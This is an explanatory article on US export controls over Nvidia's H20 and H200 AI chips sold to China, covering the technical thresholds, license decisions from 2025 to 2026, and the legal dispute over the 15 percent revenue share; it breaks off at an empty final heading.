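# US export controls on AI inference chips sold to China: the dispute over Nvidia's H20

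## The H20 chip and the rules it was built to meet

The H20 is a data-center AI chip that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, designed for customers in China. Nvidia introduced it in late 2023, just after the United States tightened its limits on chip exports. It does arithmetic far more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but has very fast memory. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes the H20 as poor for training large AI models but excellent for running them.

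In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for sales of the H20 to China. It reversed course in July, arranged in August to take a share of the revenue, and later allowed sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. Much of the argument over these decisions is about the technical question of whether the capacity to run AI models now matters as much for building the best ones as the capacity to train them. Following that argument requires knowing what each task requires of a chip.

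### Training a model and running it

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which a chip combines with an input to compute an output. Training means adjusting the weights to improve the model's performance. A developer might feed the model trillions of words of text and correct the weights slightly each time the model predicts the next word badly. Developers call this first, large stage pre-training. Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a question.

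Inference has two phases that make different demands on a chip. During prefill, the chip processes the whole input in parallel. If the task is to summarize a fifty-page contract, the input is thousands of words long, and the speed of this phase depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. During decode, the chip generates the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it.

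Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. To produce each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights again, and it does only a few calculations with each number it fetches. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each requires the chip to read 70 gigabytes per token. If the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, the chip can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its processor. Operators get more tokens from each read by serving many users together. Manufacturers raise bandwidth by stacking memory and packaging the stacks beside the processor, an arrangement known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

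*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that from the mid-2000s through 2025, the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A modern chip therefore tends to have more arithmetic capacity than decode needs, and a designer can remove a good deal of it before decode slows much.

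In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. For example, a model might practice on programming exercises, with automatic tests rewarding code that works. Each attempt is called a rollout, so trying the same geometry problem sixteen times produces sixteen rollouts. Producing a rollout is inference, even though it happens during training. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of working before it answers, and all of that working is decode. If asked how many zeros are at the end of the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100, it may write several hundred words of working before it answers 24.

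In this dispute, an inference chip is an AI chip whose memory speed is high relative to its arithmetic speed. The H20 is the main example. It can also train models, though slowly, and chips that are better at training can also run models well.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export controls on AI chips. Its basic tool is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and describes the goods it covers by their measurable properties. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090.

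Products on the list can still be sold, but exporting them to particular destinations requires a government license, which officials can refuse, delay or grant with conditions. A chip that falls even slightly outside the thresholds in 3A090 generally needs no license for an ordinary commercial customer in China. The license requirement also applies to chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan, because foreign direct product rules extend American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software.

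BIS reviews license applications with other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, under a review policy set by its regulations. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start with no default and weigh the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS has also used a presumption of approval for AI chips bound for many countries of less concern than China. The same license requirement can therefore be a near-ban or a formality depending on the review policy, and an administration can move a long way from one to the other without changing any chip threshold.

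BIS can require a license for a particular product without adding an entry to the list, by sending a named company an "is informed" letter. The H20 requirement began with such a letter in April 2025. BIS can also control how a chip is used, so a chip outside 3A090 may still need a license if it is going into a supercomputer in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigned against the H20 sales, argued in 2025 that the largest Chinese orders were probably headed for clusters big enough to fall under that rule.

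### The 2022 rule and the H800

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added advanced AI chips to the control list under entry 3A090 and set a presumption of denial for most applications to send them to China. The entry covered only chips that met two conditions.

One condition set a threshold of 4,800 for a chip's processing performance, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers involved. BIS gave the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 by performing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's A100, the company's leading chip before the H100,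 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores 4,992.

The other condition was that an AI chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must keep passing intermediate results to one another, and chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. BIS excluded traffic with "volatile memories", which include the working memory packaged beside an AI processor, so the 2022 rule did not measure memory bandwidth.

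A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so failing either one exempted it. Nvidia cut the link speed of the A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It also cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 and called that version the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as basically identical to the originals, except that the H800 has reduced 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs and AI mostly does not. By their figures, the best Nvidia chip that could go to China under the 2022 limits had the same arithmetic score as the unrestricted H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Both had 1/3.54 of the score of Nvidia's best chip of 2025.

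According to the Institute for Progress, the H800 was on sale in China for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s for the models that made it famous, and its engineers wrote software to compensate for the slow links between chips. BIS had expected those links to make the H800 poor for training, but they turned out to be tolerable for a buyer with good engineers.

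### The 2023 rule and the H20

BIS rewrote the entry a year later. In the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials explained that chips below the 2022 limits could provide nearly the same capability for training AI models as the chips above them. They dropped the link test, as the National Law Review noted in its summary for exporters, and put a measure of density in its place. (The preamble is confusing here. A reply to one commenter has BIS keeping the transfer-rate test, but the text of 3A090 contains none. A much lower limit on transfer rate remains in a different entry, 3A991, which brings no general license requirement for China.)

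The arithmetic score got a proper name, total processing performance, or TPP, and a tighter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so in practice the calculation is the speed on the maker's data sheet multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS also ruled out the inflated speeds that manufacturers quote for data with many zeros.

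Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimeters. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts, which covers all current AI processors. BIS added this measure because, with a ceiling on TPP alone, a Chinese buyer could match the restricted chips by connecting a larger number of small ones, each under the ceiling. A small chip with the same performance density as a large one now needs a license at a TPP well below that ceiling.

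Now take the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 148 × 16 gives a TPP of 2,368. At 8 bits the speed doubles to 296 trillion and the product is again 2,368. For density one needs the area. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with much of its arithmetic disabled, and 2,368 ÷ 814 is about 2.9. A data-center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any of four tests:

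- **3A090.a.1:** a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H20 has about half that.
- **3A090.a.2:** a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more. The H20 has enough TPP, but its density is about half the limit.
- **3A090.b.1:** a TPP of at least 2,400 and below 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 and below 5.92. The density of the H20 is well inside this range. Its TPP is 32 points too low.
- **3A090.b.2:** a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 and below 5.92. Here the TPP is high enough, and the density, at 2.9, is just too low.

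The H20 falls below the limit on one test by 1.3 percent and on another by about 9 percent. These margins strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to the limits. The density test also explains why the H20 is a very large, expensive piece of silicon with the computing power of a much smaller one. At a TPP of 2,368, density stays below 3.2 only if the silicon measures more than 740 square millimeters. Disabled circuits still count toward the area, so switching off part of an H100-sized chip lowers both its TPP and its density. A compact new chip with the same TPP would have needed a license.

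A data-center chip just over the 2,400 line could still qualify for sale to China without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a license exception for data-center chips under the two "b" tests. The exporter could notify BIS before shipping, and if no agency objected within 25 calendar days, the sale could go ahead, provided the customer was not a military one. Nvidia avoided this procedure, and perhaps an objection, by keeping the H20 below the line. Refusal became nearly certain only for chips that met the "a" tests. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a great many Nvidia data-center chips released since 2020 would meet or approach those tests.

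They find that most of the chips in their data from 2020 onward fall under the 2022 limits or the stricter later ones, but they do not count the "a" and "b" tests separately.

### Memory bandwidth, which the rule left out

The 2023 rule set no limit on how much memory an AI chip could carry or how fast the chip could read it, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100. The table compares these two chips with the H200 and with the MI308, which Nvidia's American rival AMD made for China. The Nvidia figures come from the company's specifications, and those for the H100 describe its most powerful version. AMD derived the MI308 from its MI300X and reportedly kept that chip's memory. The ceiling given for the MI308's TPP comes from the rule, under which AMD would have needed a license to sell the chip to Chinese data centers if its TPP were 4,800 or above.

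| Chip | TPP | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI308 | below 4,800 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP and 119 percent of its memory bandwidth, so its ratio of bandwidth to TPP is about eight times the H100's. This ratio alone doesn't determine how fast the H20 runs real workloads, since prefill still depends on arithmetic speed.

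Leaving memory out of the new thresholds was reasonable in October 2023. Language models had improved mainly through pre-training larger models on more text. In pre-training, as in prefill, the chip processes many tokens in parallel, so it uses each weight it fetches for many calculations and is usually limited more by arithmetic than by memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was explicit that it was targeting training. It put the thresholds under a heading that gives their purpose as ensuring that chips "for AI training" are controlled, and when it asked the public how to refine them, it asked which chips would raise concerns for training large-scale AI systems. It also invited proposals for hardware that would permit small and medium training runs while blocking large ones.

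Still, the thresholds never fully matched the reasons for them. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by citing military decision-making, electronic warfare and mass surveillance in China, which are uses of finished models and therefore involve inference. The 2023 preamble also refers to the "development and deployment" of AI models. Officials were worried about both training and inference but set thresholds based on training, presumably because they thought a country unable to train the best models would have nothing very dangerous to deploy.

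OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, eleven months after the rule, made that view harder to hold. It was the first prominent reasoning model, and OpenAI reported that its results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Both require inference, the first to generate rollouts and the second to work through each question at length. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of comparable ability, and published its weights. The H20, which Chinese companies could still legally buy from Nvidia, had plenty of memory bandwidth.

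According to Rhodium Group, some observers took R1 as proof that chip controls had failed to preserve an American lead. Others replied that DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, and that the controls should now extend to the H20 to limit how widely China could deploy such models. The Institute for Progress went further, arguing that inference had become critical to making frontier models because developers use it to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, as well as to get better answers from finished models. This argument is more contested than the one about deployment, and unlike that one, it depends on the H20 contributing to the next generation of models.

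In December 2024 BIS began restricting sales to China of high-bandwidth memory as a separate component, using a limit on bandwidth per unit of area. The restriction did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company that could not buy the newer kinds of memory stack on their own could still buy them attached to an H20.

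## US decisions on chip sales to China, April 2025 to November 2026

### April 2025: a license requirement for the H20

Chinese demand for the H20 rose quickly in early 2025. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Reuters, April 15, 2025), Nellis and Freifeld attributed the rise to the popularity of DeepSeek's low-cost models and named Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, among the buyers. The Institute for Progress put those three companies' outstanding orders at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion.

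On April 9 the US government told Nvidia it would need a license to export the H20 to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both notices to investors the next day. The Commerce Department then confirmed that it was requiring licenses for the H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Its spokesperson said the department was carrying out the president's directive to protect national and economic security. Nvidia said officials had given it a more specific reason, that the chips might go into a supercomputer in China.

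The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter based on the supercomputer restriction in the export regulations (15 CFR 744.23). According to the Institute for Progress, that restriction covers a sale only if three conditions are met. The product must fall under one of the entries listed in the section, as the H20 does. The destination must be Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The product must also be going into a supercomputer.

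The last condition is hard to establish because the prohibition applies only if the exporter knows about the supercomputer or has reason to believe it exists, and a chip seller may not know how a customer will arrange 50,000 chips. But if BIS sends a company a letter saying that its product carries an unacceptable risk of ending up in a supercomputer, the company needs a license regardless of what it knows about a particular buyer. The Institute also suggested a milder alternative, a "red flag" letter, which would have required Nvidia to investigate its customers but would not have stopped the shipments by itself.

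The regulations define a supercomputer by speed and size: at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is a room about 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling.) The Institute estimated that a site could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it met that definition. The estimate matches the H20's speed of 74 trillion calculations a second in TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia counts as 32-bit, since 200 petaflops divided by 74 trillion is about 2,700. In full 32-bit arithmetic the H20 runs at 44 trillion, which would put the limit at about 4,500 chips. The choice of format makes little difference to the argument. To stay under the limit, the three Chinese buyers would have had to spread 1.3 million chips over roughly 500 sites using the Institute's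 estimate, or nearly 300 using the higher limit, and AI companies have strong reasons to concentrate their chips.

The Institute also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Tencent's reports suggest that it may have used H20s to train a model called Hunyuan-Large. Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took, but the Institute calculated that a cluster below the supercomputer threshold would have needed at least four months. This evidence is fairly weak, and weaker than the size of the orders, because a company might well spend four months on a training run.

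The Institute published its case on the day of Nvidia's disclosure, urging BIS to send a letter that Nvidia had received six days earlier. According to an editor's note added later, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer restrictions, but Nvidia's disclosure referred only to a risk. The difference matters a little because BIS can require a license based on a risk, without finding that anyone has broken a rule.

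The reason officials gave in April was narrower than the argument outside government, and did not mention reasoning models or inference. But the letter's restrictions were broader than that reason. They covered a customer who wanted a hundred H20s for a chatbot as well as one building a huge cluster, so in practice they controlled the product regardless of its use. According to Nvidia's filing, they applied to the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds did not include memory bandwidth.

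### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. On May 28, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion, which it said was lower because it had reused some of the materials. AMD, which sold far fewer AI chips, warned of charges of up to $800 million on the MI308.

The restriction also reduced Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth before the quarter ended on April 27. It forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter and estimated that this would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction. The lost revenue therefore comes to roughly $10.5 billion in less than four months. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to this total would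 count some chips twice, because Nvidia wrote off some of the chips it had hoped to sell.

The restriction was expensive even for Nvidia, but it did not threaten the company's business. H20 sales made up about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter, and the charge cut its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) from 71.3 to 61.0 percent. Total revenue was still 69 percent higher than a year earlier.

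### July and August 2025: licenses without shipments

In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licenses for the H20, though the law still required a license. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, described the government's change of position as a quiet reversal of policy after three months.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as leverage in the trade talks with Beijing.

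These reasons fit together poorly. If the H20 was too weak to matter, the April restriction had been a mistake, and lifting it was a small concession to offer for magnets. But if Beijing wanted the chip enough to trade for it, somebody in China expected it to be useful. Neither Lutnick nor Bessent explained why officials no longer worried about supercomputers, the only reason they had given Nvidia in April. Officials may have found a way to manage the risk through license conditions, but they did not publish any.

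On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on August 27, 2025 (its financial year runs ahead of the calendar), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that the government had begun reviewing license applications in late July. Some customers in China had since received licenses, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Fortune (2025) dated the first licenses to July, while an Nvidia filing quoted by Capital Brief dates them to August, which fits better with a review that began in late July. By the time of the call, officials had also told Nvidia that they expected 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. Fortune (2025) reported that they had not put this expectation into any regulation.

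Nvidia earned nothing from the H20 in China in the quarter that ended in July, though it sold some of its stock elsewhere and recorded a $180 million benefit. It left Chinese sales of the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying H20s, and in November Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for that quarter, roughly one percent of what it had sold in the weeks before the April letter.

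### December 2025 and January 2026: the H200

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that conditions on the sales would protect national security. The decision followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump did not extend the permission to Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that direct exports of those chips to China remained forbidden.

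Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger step than letting the H20 back in. The H200's TPP is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the level at which BIS presumed denial. Lutnick had defended H20 sales by pointing to the chip's weakness. Officials could not defend H200 sales by calling the chip poor at training, because American companies had trained leading models on chips with the same arithmetic speed. How much inference matters is therefore less decisive for the H200 than for the H20, since even someone who thinks only training capacity counts has reason to object to selling the H200.

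Trump's announcement did not itself change the regulations. The H200 was covered by 3A090, and license applications for it faced a presumption of denial until BIS issued a rule in mid-January 2026 that moved the chip to case-by-case review. The rule kept the existing thresholds for requiring a license but added ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth, below which a chip could qualify for case-by-case review. The H200 falls below these ceilings, but Nvidia's main Blackwell chips do not.

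BIS will consider an application under the new policy only if the exporter meets several conditions. One is that shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed 50 percent of shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s to American buyers, for example, it could send at most 300,000 to China. The cap rises whenever American companies buy more, and is not based on a judgment about how many chips in China would be too many.

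The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay orders from American customers or use up production capacity that those customers need. This addresses the Institute for Progress's 2025 objection to the H20 orders. The Institute argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so any production slot used for a Chinese order was one that an American company could have used. Compliance is hard to check because only Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, know in detail what else a production line could have made in a given month. BIS therefore has to rely largely on what the exporter certifies.

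Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quoted a BIS press release on other conditions for the buyer and the chip. The Chinese purchaser must have adopted export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers. Screening matters because a cloud company may rent its chips to others. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product to verify its performance and security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States before they go to China, and the administration charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter.

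Members of Congress remained worried. At a hearing that week, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. According to Nextgov, the lawmakers and expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but all of them warned that wider access to American chips would help its AI companies and its military.

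A week later, on January 21, the committee approved a bill by Mast by 42 votes to 2. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department require a license for exporting certain chips, and the Trump White House opposed it. Commerce already required such licenses under its own regulations, but BIS could reverse those itself, as the January rule had just shown. A statute would limit that freedom. The vote shows that some Republicans also opposed the sales. It did not bind the administration, and BIS went ahead with approvals under its new policy.

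### 2026: many approvals and few deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. None had received a chip, according to the Reuters report *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). In July the department approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to at least three more buyers, including a unit of the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE.

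The number of chips covered by these approvals did not become public until November 19, when Rep. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published some of the licensing information. Export license applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee on request, as Rep. Gregory Meeks's office explained when he and Senator Elizabeth Warren made their own request. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put the license requests at 3.4 million AI chips and the approvals at more than 879,000.

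Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Those four account for a little under a third of the total. The committee singled them out because the Pentagon lists all of them as Chinese military companies. The listing does not automatically bar a company from receiving American chips, and a firm like Tencent has many civilian uses for them. Still, BIS was accepting that these buyers would keep the chips from the armed forces, which is difficult to verify once the chips are in China.

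The total combines Nvidia and AMD products, which differ in speed and memory, so it cannot be converted directly into an amount of computing power. Approvals were about a quarter of requests, but BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may have been pending and companies may have requested more than they expected to get. Most importantly, a license only permits a sale, so actual sales may have been lower than the approved total.

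Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, testified to the committee on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, and, in Quaggin's account, called the quantity "trivial". His bureau had approved several hundred thousand chips by the end of May, but hardly any had arrived by mid-July, mainly because Beijing was restricting imports.

His testimony did not satisfy critics in either party. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration had turned export controls into a bargaining chip with China. He pointed out that the department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. (American companies need a license to supply anyone on that list, and BIS will probably deny it.) AsiaOne reported that, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, the department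 had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. This fits what Lutnick and Bessent had said about the H20 a year earlier and suggests that trade diplomacy affected chip decisions throughout the period.

Kessler told the committee that more regulation of AI chips was coming but gave no details. He also defended May 31 guidance about Blackwell chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries might have obtained through a loophole. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why the guidance appeared to let them keep such chips. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report themselves.

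The quality of the reviews has also come into question. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The protection that case-by-case review offers depends on how thoroughly officials examine each buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* described an investigation that found two approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military. Mast's committee accused Nvidia of asking to sell through intermediaries that were possible fronts for smuggling. The Information's report relies on anonymous sources, and the accusation against Nvidia comes from an opponent of the sales. But if the account of the two buyers is right, BIS missed problems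 that a visit to their registered addresses would have revealed.

### From first deliveries to Nvidia's halt

Deliveries picked up somewhat in the second half of 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had let in a limited number of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. The US had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, by James's understanding, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. The committee's figure for Tencent is higher, at 150,000, perhaps because it includes AMD chips. By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

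Nvidia's accounts are the strongest evidence of how much it sold. Kress reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, all from the Hopper generation of data-center chips, which includes the H200. She did not say how many chips were sold. At $20,000 each, probably a low price for an H200, that would be 120,000 chips, or about one in seven of those the United States had approved by May. At a higher price, the share would be smaller. The quarter's revenue from these sales was still about half of what Nvidia made from the H20 in early 2025, before the April letter.

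Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. If Nvidia had sold those chips during the quarter, $2.4 billion would work out at $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Nvidia could not have delivered them much earlier either, because in July Kessler described exports to the mainland and Hong Kong as trivial. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

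On the November 17 call where she reported the $2.4 billion, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne reported that Kress had become interim chief executive the week before, when Huang resigned while facing allegations about his personal relationships. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) linked the allegations to increased scrutiny of the company's Chinese business.

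Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, commented only in general terms, saying that the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That could refer to pressure from Washington, Beijing's import restrictions or both. Beijing's restrictions alone would be a sufficient commercial reason to stop sales, since a company has little to gain from shipping more chips to a market where hundreds of thousands may already be sitting in a warehouse.

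Nvidia made the decision to halt sales, and Kress did not say that the US government had revoked any licenses. The halt did not change the January rule, so Nvidia could resume sales to approved customers without a new US government decision, provided that its licenses remained valid and the Chinese government let the chips in.

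## The 15 percent revenue share and the 25 percent tariff

Each time the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell a chip to China, it asked for money. In August 2025 it sought 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308. It raised the figure to 25 percent for the H200, and since January 2026 has collected it as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Both charges face serious but somewhat different legal objections.

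### The deal of August 2025

The 15 percent arrangement came out of a meeting between Trump and Jensen Huang in early August. According to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*, Trump told Huang he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" for permission to sell. Trump later said he had first asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down to 15. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the government would grant licenses only if Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and that officials had not yet decided what to do with the money.

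Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported while the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the US government sets, according to TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle*. Gordon's *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China.

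Maginative estimated that the government's share would exceed $1 billion a quarter if sales recovered. That is roughly 15 percent of the $7.1 billion in H20s that Nvidia had sold or hoped to ship in the quarter when the April letter arrived. In late August, Kress thought Nvidia could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, which would have meant a payment of up to $750 million.

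The 15 percent share was still only an expectation, with no regulation behind it, when Nvidia made its August filing. In the filing, Nvidia warned investors that a request for the money could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors who had no such arrangement. According to Game Industry Library (2025), the roughly $50 million of H20s that Nvidia sold in the following quarter was its total under the licenses, so the arrangement could have raised at most $7.5 million from Nvidia by the end of that quarter.

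### Two prohibitions and a missing power

Article I, Section 9, Clause 5 of the Constitution bans export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress cannot waive this ban, and the courts have applied it to charges not called taxes. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it looked like a tax, even though Congress had approved it.

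A charge on exports can survive a legal challenge if it pays for a service. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) describes how one federal appeals court considers whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it is connected to what the government provides in return. Both factors weigh against the 15 percent share. BIS does about the same work to review an application for $1 billion of chips as for $10 million, but the payment would be a hundred times larger.

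The other prohibition is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its licensing powers. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "[n]o fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. The executive branch has to obey this provision unless Congress repeals it.

Dong adds that even without these two provisions, the president would need permission from Congress to raise revenue, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. No statute authorized a 15 percent charge on chip sales.

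One defense of the arrangement is that the companies paid voluntarily, in a side agreement, so BIS charged nothing for the application itself. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky" even on that assumption. Trump's account also weakens this defense, since he said he had asked for the money because he was giving Nvidia "a release". A payment is not voluntary if a company needs a license to sell and cannot get one without paying.

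The government could also read the statute as banning only filing charges, not a share of later sales. The wording leaves some room for this reading, but it would be strange for Congress to forbid a $500 processing fee while allowing a $500 million charge on sales.

The best reply is that the H20 may not be an article "exported from any State," because Nvidia can ship it from Taiwan to China without it ever entering an American state. Dong concedes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. But the reply works only against the constitutional ban on export taxes. The ban on license fees and the rule that only Congress can tax are not limited to goods exported from a state.

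Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and wrote to encourage lawsuits, which is some reason to discount her confidence. But others reached similar conclusions. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was a standard tax under another name and that he did not expect it to last.

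### Putting a price on a security risk

Some critics would object to the payment even if it were legal. In a September 2025 letter, Rep. Linda Sánchez and fourteen other House Democrats argued that if the chips pose an unacceptable security risk, "there is no percentage of sales" that could justify accepting it (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Scissors made the same point from the right, likening giving up security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget.

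Officials denied that they were trading national security for revenue. A US official quoted by The Deep Dive said the administration believed the sales did not compromise national security, and Trump made the same case by calling the H20 obsolete. If they were right, it is hard to see why the H20 still needed a license, except to give the government something to charge for.

A government might reasonably accept a small security risk in return for a large benefit, as it does in many trade decisions, but a percentage of revenue is a poor tool for making that trade. The Treasury collects more as more chips go to China, which gives it a reason to favor the large orders that BIS ought to examine most closely. Officials also published no estimate of the risk to compare with the revenue.

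### How the tariff replaced the revenue share

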